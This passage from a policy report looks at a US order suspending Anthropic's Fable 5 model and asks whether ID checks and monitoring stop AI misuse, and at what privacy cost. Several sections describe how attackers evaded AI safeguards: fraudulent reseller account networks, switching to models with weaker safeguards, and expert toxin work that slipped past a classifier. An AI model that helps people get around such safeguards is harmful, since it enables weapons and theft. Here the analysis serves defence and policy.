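The government's case for acting by letter is that the matter was urgent. Fable 5 was already in public use, and ordinary rulemaking requires public notice and comment, which takes far longer than an attacker needs. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, presented the order as a last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. There was also a reason for secrecy, because a public explanation could have helped attackers find the bypass. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need the sign-off from other departments that licence decisions normally require. He also said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

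Critics generally did not dispute that the government needs an emergency power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The five senators wanted a law that would still let the government act quickly, and offered to receive sensitive material in a classified annex. They argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the order. A single share price is weak evidence, but a business that lost its main software supplier overnight has an obvious reason to find another.

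Urgency is a better justification for the first letter than for the 18 days that followed. The government could have given Anthropic its specific grounds in a private letter without revealing them to anyone else, but the company said it received no such details. Lutnick named Chinese and Russian military intelligence as the danger, but Fortune (2026) reported that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks. Including an expiry date would not have delayed the order either.

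Without stated criteria, outsiders also could not rule out a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of Claude. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was.

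### Would identity checks have kept the models open?

Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for US citizens and permanent residents on the night of 12 June if it had known which users they were. Some lawyers drew that lesson, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

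Such controls would have to go well beyond the passport and selfie that Anthropic already asks of some users. An Indian citizen with permanent US residence was allowed to use the models, but a passport check alone would have wrongly indicated that they were barred. Business customers are even harder to check, because Anthropic would have needed reliable information about the staff of every business customer, and perhaps about those businesses' own users, to comply. A check on Legion, for example, would have identified a Californian company but not the Canadians writing its software.

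The government probably did not want Americans to keep Fable 5 either. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant the model could not stay available, Lutnick answered, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post reproduced on Backlist. This fits the demand made before the letter to fix the model or withdraw it altogether. A company able to filter out foreigners might have faced a different order.

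The opposite worry is that good nationality checks would make it easier to exclude foreigners and keep them out. The June order also took the models away from Americans, so American businesses had their own reasons to want it lifted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic within two days. If only foreigners had lost access, there would probably have been less pressure in Washington, and an order with no end date could have lasted longer. The return of Mythos 5 partly supports this. Selected US organisations got it back on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June. But Fable 5 came back to users everywhere at the same time.

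The case for checks is therefore strongest for organisations that the government already knows and trusts, and much weaker for the general public. When the controls ended, the Commerce Department restored foreigners' access without requiring Anthropic to identify them, and neither Lutnick nor Anthropic mentioned nationality checks among the commitments they described.

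## Do identity checks and monitoring prevent misuse?

Monitoring catches some misuse of AI models, and investigators have traced some of it to particular companies and individual researchers. There is much less evidence that identity checks keep determined people out. AI companies report that banned users return through new accounts, and older identity rules for banks and South Korean websites had modest measurable effects. Both tools are more promising when applied to a small group of users with access to a dangerous capability than to everyone who uses a chatbot.

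### Deterring, blocking, detecting and tracing

An identity check or monitoring system might deter people from attempting misuse, block those who try, detect misuse as it happens, or trace it to whoever is responsible. A measure can do one of these well and fail at the others, so each effect needs its own evidence.

Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure because someone who never attempts misuse leaves no record. A company could introduce a check for some randomly chosen users before others and compare how often each group attempts misuse. It would also need to know whether the deterred users had moved to another provider or to an open-weight model.

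Blocking is easier to test, because a company can hire people to try to get past its check with forged documents or resold accounts and count how many succeed. The number of applicants who fail the check is a poor substitute for this test, since honest people with blurry photographs fail too.

To measure how well its software detects misuse, a company has to find out what the software missed. It can plant test accounts that behave like attackers, or ask staff to review a random sample of conversations the software did not flag. Counting bans is not enough, because bans may double when there is twice as much misuse or when the software has improved.

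An identity check helps trace an offender if the company's records lead to the right person and payment details or network addresses would not have done so without an ID. Tracing usually comes too late to stop the first offence, but it can prevent a second.

AI companies have mostly published case studies, which fall well short of these tests but do reveal how attackers respond to bans.

### Fake accounts used to copy Claude

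In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts on both Anthropic's API and cloud platforms. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests to make it harder to spot.

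Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers did not deter these companies. Closing accounts blocked them only briefly, because the resellers replaced each banned account.

Monitoring was more successful. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The discovery didn't end the campaign immediately. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

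Anthropic traced the campaigns by comparing network addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests, sometimes with help from other companies. It linked some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These methods did not require identity documents. An ID check on a fraudulent account might only have revealed the name of the person who had lent, sold or lost the document.

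After these discoveries, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. In April it began checking some users' IDs. The copying continued on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese technology company Alibaba alone. Alibaba began with nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

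This increase does not prove that the new checks failed. There might have been more copying without them, and Anthropic may have become better at finding it. Many of the accounts may also never have faced a check, because Anthropic asks only some users for ID, such as after it detects resale or use from an unsupported country. Anthropic bans accounts that fail, but its description of the checks does not include how many accounts passed or how many banned users came back. Those numbers would be much better evidence of how well the checks block people than the volume of copying.

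Anthropic also found that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, had used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would have verified the account's owner, who was a victim of the theft, so only monitoring could have revealed that someone else was using the key.

### What the companies' own cases can show

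The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. An earlier Anthropic study examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out other accounts banned in that period because they had too little detail to assess the attackers' techniques. Neither publication includes attackers whom the company never noticed. We therefore cannot use these cases to determine what share of misuse the companies catch, whether misuse is rising, or how much harm the bans prevented.

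Such cases are better evidence of what attackers do when a company makes misuse harder. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic deterred a determined attacker from using Fable, but not from using other models. It did this with safeguards on Fable's answers, not with an identity check.

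OpenAI has seen similar movement between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after the company disrupted it. The operators used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A provider can therefore correctly count a ban as a success even if it has little effect on the operation as a whole.

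The best argument for identity checks in these reports comes from biology. Anthropic describes researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The same techniques could produce a painkiller or a weapon. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through because it is designed to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds. The company eventually banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that software cannot reliably judge a user's intent in such technical work, and that the most advanced biological capabilities should be available only through trusted-access programmes.

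The classifier's limits are a good reason to check who the user is, but they don't prove that vetting would work. A state laboratory can put forward a real scientist with a genuine passport and a university post, so the provider would have to be willing to refuse people because of the institution behind them. It would also have to know who was actually using the account. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a check on the account holder would have identified the reseller, not the scientist.

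### How much criminal money do banks' checks stop?

Long-term evidence from banks, which have verified their customers and reported suspicious transactions for decades, is discouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011) calculated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) put the share of criminal profits finally confiscated in the European Union at 1.1%. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimated that the whole system reduces criminals' finances by less than 0.1%, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

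All of these percentages depend on rough guesses about the total amount of criminal money, because criminals don't report it. They also measure recovered money, which reflects detection and tracing. The checks may lead some criminals to avoid banks, or to pay a launderer a large share of their profits to get around them, and neither effect would appear in the figures. A low recovery rate is therefore compatible with useful deterrence, but anyone who cites banking as a model for AI needs other evidence that the checks work.

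In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman directly tested whether identity checks block misuse. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies without revealing the owners, and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries whose business is forming companies for clients. International standards require these firms to identify their customers. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth it asked for none at all. Firms in rich countries were less likely to ask for proper identification than firms in well-known tax havens.

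A large AI company that runs the same software check on every customer would probably be more consistent than thousands of small firms. But customers also reach AI models through resellers, and an attacker needs only one careless or dishonest reseller. A KYC duty that covered only the AI company would leave that weakness in place.

### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. From 2009, the law applied to any site with more than 100,000 daily visitors. Users typically entered the registration number that the state gives every resident. They could still comment under a nickname, but they knew that the authorities could identify them, which the government hoped would deter abuse.

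The measured effect was small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, the national regulator, abusive posts made up 13.9% of comments in 2007, and their share fell by 0.9 percentage points the following year. In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti found that swearing and hostile language did decrease overall, but mainly among people who commented once or twice, while the most frequent commenters hardly changed.

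Both findings come from comparing behaviour before and after the law, so other changes in those years could have affected them. Still, an identity check would plausibly have the same uneven effect on AI users, discouraging someone who is merely curious about a forbidden request but not a group that already buys accounts in bulk.

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million people from Nate and Cyworld, two popular Korean sites run by the same company. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule in August 2012, five years after it took effect. The court found no clear reduction in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign websites, which the law did not cover. It also objected to restricting everyone's speech because of a minority.

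### The Tumbler Ridge case

Korea's experience is about deterrence. Monitoring can also detect threats, but someone still has to decide what to do with a warning. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but did not inform the police. On 10 February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

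Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) made the earlier ban widely known. According to Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the conversations did not meet its "imminent and credible risk" standard for a police report. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reported that the attacker also had another ChatGPT account.

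OpenAI's monitoring detected the misuse, but its ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. Limiting each person to one verified account might have kept the attacker off, but it would not have helped the reviewers decide whether to call the police. No one can know whether a call would have prevented the shooting, because the police would have needed grounds to act eight months before it happened.

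In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said it had made its criteria for reporting accounts more flexible because a person planning violence may never tell ChatGPT the target, method and time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. According to Global News, the company said it made the first changes "several months" before the letter. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to go further by reviewing every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsidering whether the police should see it, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

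Some of the victims' families have asked the courts to recognise a duty to report, and in September British Columbia joined them by suing OpenAI in California. The province alleges that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Its claim begins with a 1976 California ruling that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. No court has extended that duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

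Canada's government has proposed milder rules than a duty to report users to the police. Under Bill C-34, introduced in Parliament on 10 June 2026, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would also have to publish its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how often it had notified them. A company without criteria could therefore comply by stating that it had none. The bill's chapter on chatbots does not itself require a report to the police, but it lets the government add further emergency measures by regulation.

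The attorney general of British Columbia has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). Parliament had still not passed Bill C-34 on 19 November, when experts urged it to do so (The Canadian Press, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026).

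The law professor Michael Geist favours more openness about companies' rules over compulsory reporting, as he argues in his article. Emily Laidlaw, who specialises in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian radio station 620 CKRM that Canada could pass a law on notifying police, but that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable".

### Why most flags can be wrong

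Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. Its detector flags 90% of the malicious users and 0.1% of the others. It will correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag about 100,000, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users will be malicious.

If the company runs the same detector on 50,000 users of a restricted capability, 100 of whom are malicious, the detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 50 legitimate users.

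| | All users | Users of the restricted capability |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Malicious users | 1,000 | 100 |
| Malicious users flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Other users flagged | about 100,000 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 64% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but the base rate, the proportion of users who are malicious, differs. A flag multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by the detector's catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate, here 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. In the general population, the odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to only about 1 to 111 after a flag. In the restricted group, they start at 1 to 499 and rise to nearly 2 to 1. With this detector, at least one user in about 900 must be malicious for half the flags to be correct.

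For half the flags in the general population to be correct, the company would have to cut its detector's false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 110,000. Adding a second, independent test of the same quality would leave 810 malicious users and about 100 others flagged. But real tests are rarely independent. If a crime novelist's violent scene misleads the first classifier, it may well mislead the second.

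Human reviewers can correct many of these mistakes. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the general system's cases would take about 16,800 hours, or more than nine full-time employees working for a year. Reviewing the narrow system's cases would take about 23 hours. Reviewers would still have to make difficult judgements, as OpenAI's did in June 2025.

The consequence of a flag therefore matters as much as the detector. A company can reasonably use weak evidence to decide which conversations to examine more closely. If a law required it to report every flagged user to the police, they would receive about 100,000 reports on harmless people along with the 900 they needed. If a flag triggered an ID check instead, those same 100,000 people would have to show a passport or risk losing their accounts.

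These figures are invented, and the true base rates are unknown. For comparison, Anthropic's September report describes a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. The company found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so these links were poor evidence of dangerous work.

The advantage of a narrow duty depends on malicious users being more common in the group it covers. If the 50,000 users had the same base rate as everyone else, probably none of them would be malicious, and the detector would still flag about 50 people. Restricting a capability that attackers particularly want should raise the proportion of applicants who are malicious, and good vetting then lowers the proportion among those admitted. If vetting kept out 80 of the 100 malicious applicants, the detector would catch 18 of the remaining 20, and only about a quarter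 of its flags would be correct. The monitoring would look less accurate even though the company was safer, so reviewers would have to assess the vetting and the monitoring together.

A narrow duty also doesn't cover most malicious users. If the restricted group is part of the same 100 million, its detector finds 90 of the 1,000 malicious users, while the general one finds 900. Lawmakers can accept that difference if the 900 malicious users outside the restricted group can do much less harm without the restricted capability. The case for a narrow duty would be weaker once attackers could get the same capability from an ordinary account or an open-weight model.

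## What do identity checks and monitoring cost in privacy?

An identity check creates a record that would not otherwise exist, and monitoring preserves conversations that a company might otherwise delete. Thieves can steal these records, courts and police can demand them, and the company that holds them can find new uses for them. People may also ask fewer questions if they think they are being watched. Large thefts are well documented, but the evidence on self-censorship is thinner and comes mostly from Wikipedia and search engines, not chatbots. Ending a duty to check or monitor users would stop new collection under that duty, but nobody could retrieve passport scans that had already been stolen.

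### What a name adds to a conversation

A stolen driving licence on its own reveals little that its holder hasn't already shown to car-rental companies. Conversations with a chatbot can be much more intimate, because people ask about symptoms, debts or a marriage they are thinking of leaving. But if the account has a made-up name and a spare email address, someone who reads the conversations still has to work out who wrote them.

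Linking identity records to records of what people ask removes the work of matching them. Someone with access to both can look up a person to read what they asked, or search for a subject to get the names of everyone who asked about it. In a country that punishes homosexuality, for example, the list of names is the greater danger because an official would not need to suspect anyone beforehand.

A pseudonym does not fully hide a user's identity. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters traced one number to a widow in Georgia from her searches. Subscribers who pay by credit card have usually already given the AI company their real names. People with free accounts therefore lose the most anonymity in an ID check, because they may have given only an email address.

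### Where the data goes

A Claude user who goes through Anthropic's ID check gives the data to Anthropic's contractor, Persona. According to Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), the company may collect not only the document and selfie but also the device's type, operating system and IP address, from which it infers the user's general location. It may also check the user's details against records from credit bureaus, utility companies, mobile networks and government registries, without telling those sources why it is asking.

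Persona destroys its measurements of a user's face either when the check is complete or within three years of the user's last interaction with Persona, depending on the client's instructions, unless the law requires it to keep them. For age checks, Persona by default deletes everything as soon as it has a result. Its policy gives no such default for identity checks.

Anthropic can therefore delete the face measurements immediately or keep them for up to three years, and it has not published its choice. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* pointed out that the privacy policy gives no retention period for IDs, selfies, videos or face templates. In June 2026 Anthropic's help page said that Persona had to delete users' data within Anthropic's limits. Anthropic has since removed that sentence, although it still says that it decides how long to keep the data.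 The page now refers to "fraud prevention partners" but names only Persona.

Persona holds the images and Anthropic holds the conversations, so a thief who broke into one company's systems would not get both. This separation gives less protection against a court order, because Anthropic can view the images on Persona's platform and match them to an account.

### Who can demand the records

OpenAI (2026) gives user data to governments only under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic has a similar rule and usually tells the user about the request. That rule covers requests from officials, but the good-faith clause in Anthropic's privacy policy also lets it volunteer information.

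Governments are asking OpenAI for user data more often. In the second half of 2024, the company received 57 requests for account details, such as names, email addresses and payment information, and 13 for content, meaning what users typed or uploaded and what the model answered. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account details and 146 for content, so both kinds grew about elevenfold in 18 months. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and some of the increase probably reflects ChatGPT's own growth.

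Most requests from authorities for user content succeed. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 such requests, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic received two in the same period and provided data for both. These counts exclude US national security requests, because the law allows companies to publish the number of those only in broad ranges. Neither company reports ID documents separately from other data, so outsiders cannot tell how often authorities have obtained them.

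Private parties can demand records too. OpenAI (2026) answers valid civil subpoenas, which a spouse might use in a divorce. A court can also override a company's promise to delete records. In May 2025 the federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. The obligation to preserve new conversations lasted until late September.

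### New uses for old data

Twitter is a well-documented case of function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it. From 2013 to 2019, the company asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then also used them to target advertising. More than 140 million users supplied this information. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle the US government's case. AI users similarly hand over data for protection when they complete an identity check.

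The evidence about Persona is less clear. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reported that researchers had found Persona checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, and that Discord, a chat platform, then scrapped a planned age-check arrangement with the company. Persona openly sells watchlist screening, so this would be function creep only if a client had told users that it was collecting their faces for another purpose, such as an age check.

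Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on identity data. However, the policy text reproduced by ConductAtlas allows it to use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic discloses this use in advance, but a mistaken flag can still override the user's opt-out.

### Thefts of ID images

In 2025 thieves obtained government IDs belonging to Discord users. *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026) puts the number at about 70,000. The victims had challenged Discord's decisions about their age, and a customer-support contractor held the images. The theft is relevant to Anthropic because its spokesperson told reporters that its checks give people with flagged accounts a way to appeal. A person reviewing an appeal needs evidence to look at, so a company may have to keep images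 that it would otherwise delete at once.

A much larger theft came to light on 1 September 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal website was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences. Brian Krebs, who wrote the report, found his own licence there, timestamped on a day he had rented a car from Hertz. Hertz was a listed client of IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for businesses such as car-rental firms and cannabis shops. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, reported that IDScan had confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September but had told search engines not to index the page.

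IDScan later told state authorities that hackers had stolen at least 13 to 15 million licences, a figure that could change as it investigates (Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). Krebs's search suggests that the total is higher. With permission, he looked for more than a dozen friends and relatives and found nine. If thieves had taken only 15 million licences, from a country with more than 230 million licensed drivers, he would have been likely to find about one. Friends and relatives who travel and rent cars are not a random sample, but the difference between nine and one is large.

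IDScan still listed the casino company Caesars Entertainment as a client, but Caesars told Krebs that it had stopped using the service in February 2025 and had not authorised IDScan to keep data from its accounts. A client that forbids its contractor to keep data also needs a way to check that the contractor complies.

Stolen licences can help criminals open credit accounts in other people's names. The security researcher Larry Baldwin told Krebs that stolen licences also endanger people in hiding, such as victims of domestic violence and protected witnesses, because image-matching software can recognise someone's face even after they have changed their name.

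IDScan mostly checks documents in person, and its breach doesn't show that Persona is insecure. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* mentions about 2,500 accessible Persona files on a US government-authorised system, but their sensitivity is unclear. Other incidents were also less serious than a theft, or are disputed. AU10TIX, which verified users of TikTok, Uber and X, left administrator credentials online for more than a year, which could have let hackers in (404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses*). *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* (Bîzgă, 2026) describes an open database that researchers attributed to the verification company IDMerit, which disputes the report (Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured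 ID verification database*).

Mysterium VPN counted 88 incidents since 2011 involving data collected to verify identity or age, according to Paganini's article. Of these, 41 exposed ID scans, selfies, fingerprints or other biometric data. Mysterium sells a privacy product, so it has an interest in alarming people, and its list includes both thefts and exposures that perhaps nobody exploited. The count also can't be converted into a risk per company without knowing how many companies hold such data. But it does show that these incidents are common enough for lawmakers to plan for them.

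### How much does quick deletion help?

A contractor that checks 10,000 people a day would hold 70,000 records at any time if it kept each for seven days, and about 11 million if it kept each for three years. A thief who copies everything in one night gets the stored records, but one who stays undetected also gets every new record as it arrives. The total number of records stolen is the number of checks per day multiplied by the sum of the retention period and the length of the intrusion, both in days.

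| Retention period | Records lost in one night | Records lost in a 180-day intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 70,000 | 1,870,000 |
| Three years | 10,950,000 | 12,750,000 |

Cutting retention from three years to seven days reduces the loss by more than 99% in the overnight theft, but only by about 85% in the longer one. Long intrusions happen. The people selling the IDScan licences claimed to have been copying new data for over a year, and Krebs saw their total rise by nearly 400,000 in a day. Only checking fewer people reduces both kinds of loss in proportion to the cut.

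### Do people ask less when they feel watched?

The best-known evidence concerns Edward Snowden's June 2013 leaks, which revealed the scale of US internet surveillance. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising and reached about 3 million a month just before the leaks. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, a drop of more than a quarter, and 14 months after the leaks they were still below 2.5 million.

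Penney compared these articles with others on less sensitive subjects, which did not show the same break. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism that spring, so part of the fall in views may have been a return to normal. Page-view counts also don't show who stopped reading or why.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017) used Google search data from the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Independent raters scored how embarrassing it would be if a friend or the government found out about each search term. Terms that were sensitive in both ways lost the most traffic after the leaks, and some of the decline was in searches about health. The decline in health searches makes it harder to attribute the effect only to would-be terrorists becoming careful, and people who stop looking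 up an illness may delay treatment.

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of other news. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of 255 participants that the US government monitors online activity, then asked all of them whether they would respond to a Facebook post about air strikes. Among participants who accepted surveillance as necessary, the reminder made those who thought their opinion was in the minority less willing to share it. The experiment measured only what people said they would do.

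None of these studies involved chatbots or ID checks. A chatbot user might be more cautious than a Wikipedia reader because they have shown a passport, or less cautious because the conversation feels private. The studies suggest that the effect depends on what people believe about surveillance. If so, a company that checks only a few accounts could still discourage many other users, who don't know whether their next question will lead to a request for ID.

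### Legal limits in the EU and the United States

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both checks that a company chooses to make and those that a law requires. A company may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to justify the period it chooses.

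What counts as necessary depends heavily on the purpose. A provider that only has to exclude minors would struggle to justify keeping a passport scan. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data-protection regulators, has said age checks "must be the least intrusive possible". A provider that wants to stop a banned user from returning has a better argument for keeping some identifying data.

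In the United States, legal protection for face data depends largely on the state. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to destroy face templates once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Persona's three-year limit matches the law's maximum. The Next Web reports that collecting such data without proper consent carries a penalty of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and that Facebook settled a class action under the law for $650 million.

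The US Constitution also protects some anonymous speech and reading, but only against the government. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a rule requiring people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign "communist political propaganda". *Lamont* is the closer parallel to identity checks for chatbots because it concerned readers who had to identify themselves to receive information.

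*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) weakened this protection for one kind of material. The Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that states may require proof of age to keep it from them, so the burden on adults was only incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, under which the Court would have had to decide whether Texas could have protected children equally well with less burden on adults.

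The *Paxton* ruling doesn't easily extend to general-purpose AI. Most of what people ask ChatGPT or Claude is lawful for a 15-year-old to read, so a state could not defend checking every user simply by arguing that minors have no right to the answers. The Texas law also forbids websites and their contractors to keep identifying information after the check. A requirement to keep logs linked to a verified name would need a different justification, such as national security, and the Court did not decide whether that would be enough. The ruling also doesn't affect checks that OpenAI or Anthropic adopts voluntarily, because the First Amendment does not bind private companies.

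### The critics and their opponents

Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation say proposals like the GUARD Act are too broad. Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future for Free Speech warned that ID requirements for chatbots burden both adults' and minors' rights of speech and association, according to Biometric Update. Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher whose licence was among the IDScan scans, told Krebs that such rules spread sensitive data among more and more contractors without enough oversight.

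Defenders of identity checks can reply that a check need not be broad or leave a lasting record. Anthropic says its check applies only to a small subset of users. A specialist contractor may protect documents better than a small AI company could. The UK government's One Login service deletes selfie biometrics after 30 days, according to Biometric Update's *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification*.

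The point about narrowness is the most convincing part of this reply, since thieves cannot steal a document that nobody collected. Using a contractor keeps IDs away from conversations, but it helps less than it seems to because it also puts customer data from many companies in one place, as happened at IDScan. The terms at large companies may not be typical. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warned that smaller firms might be tempted to make money from age-check data, and noted that Character.AI, a popular companion chatbot, reserved the right to share user data with advertising partners.

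Quick deletion works well for age checks but conflicts with other reasons for asking for ID. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person requires some lasting record of who has already verified, and so does a ban meant to apply even if the user signs up with a new email address. The company could keep less than a full image of the ID, and technical methods can reduce the record further, but it could not recognise a user a year later if lawmakers made it delete the whole record immediately.

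### What would end with the duty?

If the identity-check requirement were repealed, the company would stop collecting new documents unless its own rules still called for them. It would delete the documents it already held as their retention periods ended, leaving less for police and litigants to demand.

EU law could speed this up. When a law requires a company to check ID, the company can use that legal obligation as its ground for processing the data. After the law is repealed, the company would have to delete the data or find another ground, most likely a "legitimate interest" in preventing fraud. Regulators could challenge that choice, but they would have to examine each company's reasons.

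No retention period applies to stolen copies. The website selling the IDScan licences disappeared soon after Krebs exposed it, but the sellers and their customers may still have the images. Victims can replace their licences, but they can't change the faces shown in the images. Copies that a company has lawfully disclosed also remain in police and court files. When a Claude user turns off training, Anthropic stops using their chats to train future models but cannot remove them from models it has already trained.

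Habits are harder to predict. Views in Penney's study were still low after 14 months, but US surveillance was still going on, so it is unclear from the study whether readers would have returned if it had stopped. People who had learned not to ask a chatbot certain questions might not notice that a law had lapsed, particularly if the company still asked some users for a passport.

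## Who loses access when identity is checked?

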